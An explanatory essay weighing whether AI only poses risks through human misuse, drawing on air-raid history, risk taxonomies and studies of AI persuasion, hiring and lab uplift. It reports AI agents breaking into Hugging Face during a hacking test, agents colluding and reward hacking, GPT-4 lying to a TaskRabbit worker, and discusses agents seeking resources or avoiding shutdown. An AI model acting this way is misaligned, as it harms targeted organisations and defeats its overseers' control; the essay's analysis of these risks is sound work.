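# Whether AI systems without bodies pose a different kind of risk from human-run institutions

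## The argument that AI can only be misused

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think the danger lies with those who build and use AI systems, who may feed them bad information or use them for bad ends. Others think the systems themselves could come to do serious harm that no person chose. Most of the systems in dispute are disembodied, meaning they are software that has no physical body and acts through text, code and network requests. Examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and a bank's program for scoring loan applications. These systems are usually compared with institutions, which are organisations such as companies, armies and ministries that act through people in defined roles. Institutions also have no bodies of their own and can do great harm.

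The disagreement reached the front pages in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety research at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Several commentators replied that the public was now afraid of the wrong thing. Their reply takes many forms, but its core goes like this:

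1. AI systems have no body.
2. AI systems have no intent, in the strict sense of a mental state of meaning to bring something about.
3. Whatever lacks both a body and intent can do harm only through faulty data or through human use.
4. So the risk from AI is the risk from the people and institutions behind it.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about AI. In support of the claim about bodies, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI depends on people for its power, chips and upkeep. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* states the claim about intent bluntly: "AI cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind." Related views include the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program handles symbols without understanding them and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that intelligence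 brings no urge to dominate.

A critic could accept that AI systems have no bodies or intentions and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on premise 3. That premise is a general claim about what harm requires, so it would have to hold for a computer worm as much as for a chatbot.

Premise 3 can also mean two different things. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that everything people attribute to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity". If that means only that people appear somewhere in the history of every harm, it is true but proves very little, since the same is true of every bridge collapse. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that somebody's choice about data or use accounts for the harm, so that a better choice would have prevented it. That claim is empirical and could turn out false in some cases.

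The column's leading example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The columnist stresses that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have stopped them. That explains how the break-in was possible, but not why the systems went after Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

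### Data problems and usage problems

Under Premise 3, harm can arise in two ways. A data problem is a harm traced to what a system learned from. Lenders and employers use software that learned from past decisions about loans and hiring, and where those decisions reflected prejudice, the software tends to repeat it. A usage problem is a harm traced to how people chose to use or deploy a system. Criminals have used voice-cloning software, which imitates a real person's speech, in scams and heists. The software works as its makers intended, and the harm comes from the criminals' purpose. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American essay from an ethics centre at UMass Boston, gives both examples and describes such harms as serious but "hardly cataclysmic".

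Someone who finds a data problem can correct the data or check the results for different groups of people, while the tools against a usage problem are laws, access limits and police work.

Real cases often mix data problems and usage problems. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the Iran war, missiles struck a school in the coastal city of Minab. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* gives 156 dead, while the Los Angeles Times column gives as many as 180. The Common Dreams piece is an opinion column, but it relays a Bloomberg investigation that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence about the site and the Pentagon's over-reliance on Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Planners were racing to identify some 1,000 targets in the war's first hours and had little time to check the list. The outdated intelligence is a data problem in a slightly loose sense, because the system used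 it as input and may never have been trained on it. The haste is a usage problem. If Bloomberg's account is right, the strike killed many people without giving any reason to doubt premise 3.

### From tool to AI agent

How well "human use" describes what happens depends on the kind of system. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes a passage of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The program selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process to write sentences. Engineers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward outputs that people prefer or that solve set problems. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares chatbots to improvisers who produce whatever words are statistically likely. That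 comparison fits the first stage of training better than the later rounds, which shift the model towards whatever earned the reward.

A chatbot in ordinary use is a tool that produces an output when a person asks and leaves every further step to people. If it drafts a fraudulent e-mail, somebody still has to send it.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a set task, using software. The loop is a fairly simple program that gives the model the task and a list of available actions, such as opening a web page, reading a file or running a command. When the model's output names one of these actions, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This continues until the output indicates that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

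Suppose a model is asked to find out why a website is slow. It first outputs a command that lists recent errors. The errors point to a database, so it next outputs a query to the database, which fails because it needs a password. The model might then ask the administrator for the password or search the disk for one. Either would help with the task, but the person who set it did not choose between them. This is why, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains, an agent's errors and its attempts to get round restrictions can have effects well beyond a single conversation.

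The distinction makes one famous story less striking. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got past a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out robots) by hiring a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit and claiming to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts cited in the Nautilus article, researchers had told the model to hire a human, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, dealt with the site on its behalf, and prompted it when it lost track. The model came up with the false excuse itself, but people carried out the steps in the world, so GPT-4 was much closer to a tool than to an AI agent.

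With a tool, a person stands between each output and its effect, so "human use" describes the situation well. With an AI agent, a person may only set a task and grant access, and a defender of premise 3 has to count everything that follows as human use too. Defining "use" that broadly makes premise 3 true by definition, and therefore uninformative about where harm comes from.

### The view as people hold it now

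Two essays from autumn 2026 reach something like the argument's conclusion, though neither author gets there by its premises.

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an article by the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) for the technology site VentureBeat, argues that the much higher risk comes from people who would train AI systems and send them on destructive missions against other people. Franzen gives two reasons for worrying less about the systems themselves. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival, and if it did turn hostile, people could fight back with other AI systems of comparable power. Neither reason depends on AI lacking a body or intent. The first supposes an AI that values things, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2. It also depends on Franzen's forecast that great intelligence comes with a regard for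 human beings, but a system might predict very accurately what people care about without treating them any better. His claim is also comparative, and he sees great value in political and industry cooperation on AI safety.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else. He notes that Coxon and Hubinger were repeating warnings familiar since at least the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and that hardly anyone in the press asked what lay behind them. For Ball, the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". The industry's role in promoting the claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, which Hubinger's figure does need, but it is no reason to think the claim false, since a company can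 profit from saying something true. Some people who make the claim also work outside the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

Ball's premises had been closer to this argument three weeks earlier. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complained that the view of AI as "merely a useful tool and also a slop factory" gets too little attention, and he listed fraud, sexual images of children and political deepfakes among the dangers that urgently need laws. He agreed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about the Hugging Face break-in, which she blames on OpenAI's engineers for mistakenly leaving a route to the internet open. On this account, the operators could have switched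 the system off at any time had they been paying attention.

Paul Dixon, a doctoral student in the philosophy of AI, replied to Ball in Prospect's *Letters* (2026) that people can recognise AI's power and risks without believing that it is conscious or thinks as they do. If he is right, premise 2 can be true without settling whether AI can only be misused.

### What speaks for it

The view does keep responsibility on people, where it can do some good. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned investigators against the phrase "rogue agent". The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the break-in. An inquiry that examined the model's behaviour but gave little attention to managers' decisions could end up helping OpenAI defend itself. In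 January, the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie (2026) had argued more generally, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, that treating an automated system as an agent obscures the people who build and use it. Companies that sell AI can take the same position. In IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the firm's work on AI ethics, calls the human being "the only accountable entity".

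All of them may be right about accountability even if premise 3 is false. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog did the biting. Similarly, a company could be fully accountable for an AI agent's actions even if it chose none of the agent's steps.

The view also fits most of the AI harms that critics cite. In the Prospect letters, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch describes shoppers falsely accused after facial recognition errors, young liver patients whom an algorithm passed over in favour of older ones, and benefit claimants who lost housing support because software flagged them as likely frauds. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* adds Lavender, a system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew up kill lists for the Israeli army in Gaza. In each case an institution used a tool, and the harm came from the data, the way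 the tool was used, or both.

These are lists of examples, though, and nobody quoted here offers a count. Almost all of the examples describe tools, as one would expect, because AI agents able to act over many steps are recent. The 2023 essay in Scientific American said the technology was far from able to plan the subgoals a catastrophe would require. But by the summer of 2026, AI agents were dividing up work and sharing discoveries in a test where they were supposed to work alone.

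One sceptic's explanation of that episode is awkward for premise 3. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) objected to accounts that gave the agents feelings and comradeship. OpenAI's own investigation pointed to extreme persistence on hard tasks and to "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. Olson blames OpenAI, which had seen warning signs months earlier. She may well be right on both counts, but the break-in happened even if the agents had no emotions.

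### Three positions

There are three positions to choose between.

- AI adds nothing to the risk from institutions. A cruel or careless institution would do the same harm with clerks and card files. The writer Richard Seymour, whom The Nation quotes, supplies the principle: "the goals, the purposes embodied in any technology, are human purposes."
- AI amplifies that risk, making familiar harms larger, cheaper or faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, insists that humans always make the final decision to shoot, but he also says that AI tools turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".
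- AI creates a risk different in kind, one that institutions without it do not pose. The likeliest source is AI agents acting in ways that nobody directed.

The argument in premises, even if it is sound, is compatible with both "adds nothing" and "amplifies". One can accept every line of it and still think that AI makes armies and fraudsters far more dangerous. Franzen seems to hold roughly this view, and so does the Los Angeles Times columnist, who finds no comfort in Cooper's remark about speed.

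Comparing AI with institutions can't settle the question, because institutions run most AI. One useful comparison is between an institution with AI and the same institution without it, such as an army that picks targets with Maven and one that picks them with staff officers and maps. The other is between an institution and an AI agent acting without direction, but there is much less evidence for this one. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a task that a company had set, in a test that the company could have stopped.

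## What makes one risk different in kind from another

Whether AI amplifies the risk from institutions or adds a new kind of risk depends partly on what "kind" means. It makes sense to call a risk different in kind when people have to do something different to prevent the harm. A risk can grow without changing in kind. A fraudster who sends ten thousand letters instead of ten does far more damage, but the police can look for him in the same way and the same warnings protect his victims.

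A risk is different in kind from an older one if it meets at least one of four tests.

1. *A new route from cause to harm.* Safeguards work by blocking particular routes. A better lock is no use against a burglar who comes through the wall, even if he takes the same things.
2. *A decision that no person made.* Laws, punishments and appeals to conscience all work on whoever is deciding. If nobody chose the step that did the damage, there is nobody at that point to deter or persuade, although there may be people earlier in the story.
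3. *The failure of controls that worked before.* People trust a control with a good record, so they are likely to find out late that it has stopped working.
4. *A change in how large, fast or reversible the harm can be.* Societies learn a good deal of what they know about safety from mistakes. That works only if they can survive the mistakes, stop them partway or repair the damage.

The test of size, speed and reversibility needs a threshold, because any amplified risk is by definition larger, faster or cheaper to cause than before. A harm is different in kind only if it has become too large to recover from, too fast for anyone to interrupt or impossible to undo, when the older version was not.

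None of the tests measures how bad a risk is, so a new kind of risk may be trivial and an old one, such as wartime famine, may kill millions.

### Tokyo and Hiroshima

Two air raids of 1945 are good cases for trying out the tests, because people were plainly responsible for both and no AI was involved. On the night of 9 March, American B-29 bombers burned a large part of Tokyo with incendiaries. On 6 August a single B-29 dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The figures below come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of the air war, and the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014).

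| | Tokyo | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | More than 330 bombers | One weather plane, then two or three bombers, one with the bomb |
| Area destroyed | 15 square miles | Just over 4 square miles |
| Deaths | 80,000 to more than 100,000 (Wellerstein) | 60,000 to 70,000 (United States Strategic Bombing Survey); 90,000 to 160,000 (Wellerstein) |
| Share of residents killed (Wellerstein) | At most 2% of the city and 7% of the target area | 26% to 46% |

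The death tolls are similar, but they took very different numbers of people to cause. The Survey estimated that a conventional raid would have needed 220 B-29s and 2,100 tons of bombs to do the same damage to Hiroshima and its people. At the usual crew of about eleven per plane, that is some 2,400 airmen instead of a few dozen. An enormous industrial programme had spent years making the bomb, but once it existed a few aircraft could deliver it.

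Tokyo was also a much bigger city. To allow for that, Wellerstein estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done if dropped on the centre of the area the Americans burned in March. It would have destroyed about 5 square miles instead of 15, but killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people. He calls this a rough estimate, and it may be high because he used a 1940 population map. Tokyo had about 7 million residents then, but by his own account some 5 million at the time of the raid. Reducing his figures in proportion still leaves at least 150,000 dead, more than the fire raid killed.

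Compared with the older risk of a fire raid, the atomic bomb partly meets the test of a new route. Fire and falling buildings killed many people in Hiroshima, as they had in earlier raids, but radiation was new. It damaged the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and most of the victims farther from the explosion had no severe symptoms for one to four weeks. The bomb doesn't meet the test of a decision that no person made, because people ordered both the fire raid and the atomic bombing.

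The atomic bomb clearly meets the test of failed controls. People could hear hundreds of bombers from a long way off, and by 1945 Japanese cities had alarms, evacuation plans and firebreaks that served as escape routes. These saved lives. One raid on Yokohama destroyed 47% of the city in less than an hour, but killed fewer than 5,000 of its 900,000 people. Hiroshima also had an alert on the morning of the bomb, but the all-clear followed because so few planes had appeared, and people did not take shelter. Until that day, it had been reasonable to treat a small number of aircraft as a sign of safety.

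Two details complicate this. The first great fire raid had already overwhelmed Tokyo's civil defences, so a control can fail because an attack is too large as well as because a weapon is new. The failure at Hiroshima was also not permanent. About 400 people were in tunnel shelters at Nagasaki when the second bomb exploded three days later, and all those well back from the entrances survived, even almost directly under the explosion. The tunnels had room for about 100,000, and the Survey thought a proper alarm would have saved many lives. A risk can be different in kind for the people who first face it and become more manageable once they understand it.

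The attacks on Tokyo and Hiroshima differed greatly in speed. The fire in Tokyo swept over 15 square miles in six hours, according to a passage from the Survey quoted in *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*. In Hiroshima the flash lasted a fraction of a second and the blast followed at about the speed of sound. Fires then spread for some time, but nobody could escape the explosion itself.

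In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the speed of nuclear war mattered more than the number of people it could kill. He thought the United States could probably have exterminated the Japanese in 1945 without nuclear weapons, by bombing, blockade, invasion and disease, since Japan was by then defenceless. He wrote that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people "that cannot be done with an ice pick". But they made it possible for a catastrophic war to happen in the time a person can stay awake, leaving little room to reflect, negotiate or stop. The other changes he listed were centralised decision-making and computer programs that might take a war out of human hands once it had begun. His worry about computer programs concerned the arsenals of the 1960s, and it would add another test for a difference in kind, which is whether any person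 made the decision.

Slowness gives people an opportunity to stop, but they may not take it, and Schelling saw that this weakened his own point. The First World War could have ended at any time after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, and the governments had years to think about it, but they went on fighting.

Needing far fewer people is, taken alone, a difference of degree. Bombs could improve gradually until a raid needs 100 planes, then 10, then one, with nothing special happening at any step. The difference becomes one of kind if some protection depended on the numbers. Hiroshima's warning system depended on the number of planes. Institutions are similarly restrained by their need for many people to cooperate, since some may refuse. The size of the crew therefore matters, even though, as Wellerstein stresses, the central moral issue in both raids is the mass killing of civilians.

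### The redescription problem

Both raids were "human use", since people designed the weapons, chose the cities and flew the planes. But that description alone would have given an air-raid warden in Hiroshima no reason to keep people in the shelters on 6 August.

The claim that AI can only be misused has the same difficulty, called the redescription problem. People make and start every AI system, so one can always trace a harm back to a person and call it misuse. Because that label fits every possible harm, it doesn't help anyone predict or prevent a particular one.

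Suppose an AI agent investigating a company's slow website finds the administrator's password on the disk, uses it and deletes a database. One explanation is that the company should not have left the password where the agent could read it. The company could have chosen differently, and an engineer can test the explanation by removing the password and running the agent again. If the agent then finds another way to delete the database, the explanation was at best incomplete. It is still much better than saying that the company misused the agent by running it at all, which would be equally true whatever the agent had done.

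The usage view is strongest when someone could have foreseen the harm with what they knew at the time and an ordinary precaution would have prevented it. It is weakest when the only relevant choice was the decision to build or use the system.

This reasoning need not excuse companies. A company can be responsible for a harm whatever explains it, as a dog's owner can be for a bite. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts how a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting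 the project. Uber is responsible under any of these explanations. The explanation still matters, because a company that blamed the vision system would have spent its money on better cameras.

The word "accident" causes similar confusion. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed unintended harms from negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

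### The argument from human frailty

A more careful version of the view that the problem is people appears in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstructed it from interviews and opinion pieces, and do not claim that any one critic holds all of it. By existential risk they mean mainly the risk of human extinction. By human frailties they mean people's ordinary limits, such as ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, and also the limits of groups and organisations. These can affect how people design, use or regulate a system. The argument goes like this:

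1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.
6. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

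The conclusion is about where to put effort, so someone could accept it and still believe that AI poses a risk different in kind, provided that better human conduct would prevent that risk.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks. They doubt step 5, because a good reason to reduce those failings is not a reason to neglect other work. We may even need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

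Swoboda and colleagues also doubt step 1. Researchers in different places might each do careful work that becomes dangerous only when somebody combines the results. A defender can reply that combining results without thinking about the risks is itself a frailty. They see merit in this reply but point out that if the defender gives it every time, then every harm from any technology is due to human frailty, and step 1 is true but trivial. This is the redescription problem again. The advice to reduce human frailty then amounts to advice to avoid doing harm, and making it more specific requires asking how a takeover might happen.

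Another objection is that AI may not be like other technologies. If a superintelligent system threatened humanity, there might be only one chance to respond correctly. That would make the risk different in kind by the test of reversibility. But the objection depends on whether such a system is possible and would be dangerous, questions the argument from frailty leaves open.

Finally, people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about AI that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason to consider more drastic precautions. The disagreement is certainly a reason to doubt that people will always judge the risk correctly, whether they warn of it or dismiss it.

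The same paper separately addresses the argument that there would be many checkpoints where people could stop a dangerous system. That argument depends on whether the checkpoints would work, while the argument from frailty depends on where the harm comes from.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the common division of AI risks into misuse and accident was incomplete. They defined misuse as people using AI unethically, and an accident as harm from a system behaving in ways that nobody intended. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Such a change may cause harm even if the technology works properly and nobody abuses it.

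Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one well-known interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, both might feel pressure to shoot first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI weapons were used in it. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

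The three types of risk differ in what would prevent the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would prevent misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer would prevent an accident. With structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

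Structural risk counts against the claim that a better choice about data or use would always have prevented the harm. It does not show that AI is different in kind from institutions, since railways posed a similar risk and were run entirely by people. In the nuclear case, the risk might be new because hiding missiles would no longer protect them, so an existing control would fail.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI harms to whole societies by who created the AI and what they foresaw and intended. The type is "diffusion of responsibility" if no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the AI. Otherwise, it is "bigger than expected" if the creators foresaw no major impact, "worse than expected" if they foresaw a major impact but no serious danger, and "willful indifference" if they saw the danger and went ahead without meaning harm. If they meant harm, it is either "criminal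 weaponization" or "state weaponization".

The main real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms belonging to many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. No one company's program was mainly to blame. The crash seems to meet the test of a decision that no person made, because nobody decided that the market should collapse, although people had chosen to run each algorithm. It happened too fast for people to respond easily, but they were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Critch and Russell warn that such damage might not always be reversible as AI spreads. Their story of how it could become irreversible, in which fully automated companies trade with one another until people can't shut them down, is fiction and doesn't show that this is likely.

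TASRA is designed to cover every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They chose accountability because it helps show where to look for risks and which policies might work. It is less helpful for deciding whether a risk is new. TASRA's questions would class both raids of 1945 as state weaponisation, which leaves out what made Hiroshima's warning system fail. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers could be classed as "bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or a case of "willful indifference", depending on what its developers had foreseen, even if it did the same thing each time.

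### Systems that are dangerous whoever runs them

Sorting harms by the people involved leaves open whether the system itself makes a difference. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) treated the AI system, its operator and the setting as three separate sources of danger. An operator may be a terrorist or merely careless, and errors are more dangerous in a hospital or power grid than on a games website. They then asked whether some systems are more dangerous than others regardless of who operates them and where.

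One proposed difference in kind is "Property X", a cluster of characteristics that includes acting like an agent, planning over a long period and understanding how to gain influence over events. A system with Property X might pursue instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal, such as getting more resources or avoiding being switched off. On this view, the danger comes from combining Property X with high capability, just as electricity harms the climate when a lot of power is generated by methods that emit a lot of carbon.

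If they are right, giving such a system to a well-meaning operator would not remove the danger, because some of the harm could come from steps that no person decided on. By contrast, the danger of a facial recognition program lies mostly with the operator and the setting. Matteucci and colleagues rated it "None/Low" for Property X, although an oppressive police force can do great harm with it.

However, Matteucci and colleagues define Property X as whatever makes an advanced AI system dangerous, so a system high in Property X is dangerous by definition. Similarly, the broadest definition of "use" makes every AI harm a usage problem. The real claim is that planning, agency and strategic awareness are what make a system dangerous, and this could turn out to be false.

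The evidence they gave for it in 2023 was mostly theoretical. They said the property had no agreed definition and could not be measured directly, and they rated seven systems as an illustration. They rated ChatGPT "Low/Medium", partly because it had no agency. Companies now run the models behind such chatbots as AI agents, so that reason no longer applies to many of the products built on them. The change also makes the claim easier to check, because a researcher can give the same model the same task for the same operator, once as a chatbot and once as an agent, and see whether harmful steps appear that nobody asked for.

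## Whether harm requires a body

The argument that AI can only be misused starts from the fact that AI systems have no bodies. People who bring up this fact may be making any of three claims, so its implications aren't obvious.

- *Acting takes a body.* Software can produce words and signals, but it can't do anything in the physical world.
- *Surviving takes a body.* A system that can't feed and repair itself depends on human upkeep and could not outlast the people who provide it.
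- *Thinking takes a body.* Real intelligence comes from living in the world, so a program without a body only imitates it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A thermostat acts on a house without thinking or looking after itself, and lichen can look after itself for centuries without thinking. People get confused when they infer one claim from another, for example by concluding that AI can't hurt anyone because it can't repair its own servers.

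### Acting without a body

In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Mark Molyneux, a technologist at the data-protection company Commvault, argues that an AI agent can't simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon because there are "real-world barriers between generating an instruction and carrying it out". He is right about nuclear weapons, but those barriers consist of officers, codes and locked equipment, which hold back people with bodies too. A president only has to speak to order a launch. Corporations don't have bodies either, but they build dams by directing people who do.

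Software was damaging physical equipment well before modern chatbots. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by interfering with their control equipment. Software therefore needs only a connection to physical equipment to damage it. But people built and aimed Stuxnet, so it isn't evidence that software is dangerous on its own.

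An AI system without a body could get such a connection by persuading or paying people, gaining access to the computers that run equipment, or directing laboratory work. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

### Persuading people

Researchers have measured persuasion most thoroughly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The partner, either an AI system or a person, tried to raise the rating, and nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

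The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for a second attempt after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

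| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

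The experiments also limited the human canvassers to typing, although they had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that rapport and a person's standing may matter more face to face. The experiments therefore show that text alone can persuade, but not how much a body would help.

Changing people's ratings is also different from getting them to act. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

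Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. This seriously limits anyone trying to win an election with a single conversation, but it matters less where the harm depends on one person doing one thing on one day, such as approving a payment. However, a £1 gift is a very small request to make of a paid volunteer, and an employee asked to break a rule has more reason to be suspicious.

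By the tests for a difference in kind, AI persuasion mainly amplifies an existing risk, since people have always talked one another into harmful things. The loss of one control could be new. The scarcity of skilled persuaders used to limit how many people a fraudster or a government could work on individually. A company that can run thousands of AI conversations at once no longer has that limit, although it still has to reach people, and messaging platforms check who is writing.

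### Hiring people

A system that can't persuade someone to help might pay them. In the best-known case, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker, but researchers did most of the practical work. In a better example, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose stock, set prices and answered customers through a messaging app. When it needed physical work done, it sent a request to Andon Labs, whose staff came in and restocked the shelves.

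The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15. Its mistakes were about prices and customers, and a person running the shop from a desk could have made them too. Lack of a body wasn't the main difficulty, since people did the physical work whenever the model asked. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year.

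The staff in that experiment knew they were working for an AI system and wanted to see how it would do. The possibility that some workers will refuse offers less protection when they see only a small piece of the job, as many clerks in cruel institutions have. Running the snack shop for a month showed that a model can direct willing people, but not whether one could keep a harmful project going with people who might become suspicious, which is a much harder question.

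### Entering the computers that run things

Computers already control many physical systems. People who warn about AI worry that companies will connect it to power grids, stock markets and weapons, where it could cause trouble in unexpected ways (Broad and Metz, 2026, *AI could possibly end humanity*). Someone would have to make those connections deliberately, unless an AI agent broke in.

AI's ability to break into computer systems has grown quickly. OpenAI has acknowledged that its GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without continuous human guidance, according to Pham's *AI and the Red Lines of a Planet under Stress*. AI agents have also entered outside organisations' computers without permission. Even Molyneux, who emphasises physical barriers, told ITPro that AI may quickly discover weaknesses that once took weeks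 or months to find.

Breaking a company's machinery takes much more than getting into its network. An intruder would also have to reach the equipment, understand it and get past any safety devices that work without the network. Stuxnet showed that this is possible, but it targeted a single type of plant, which its makers evidently knew very well. Evidence that AI agents can find weaknesses in software doesn't establish that they can carry out the other steps.

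*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is sceptical of predictions of doom but accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". It finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. On this view, harm does not require a body, but the danger is mostly familiar.

### Directing work in a laboratory

The best evidence that hands-on skill matters comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google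 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had done very well on written biology tests, so from those scores alone one would expect the group with AI to be far ahead.

But nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, so Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual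 threshold for statistical significance.

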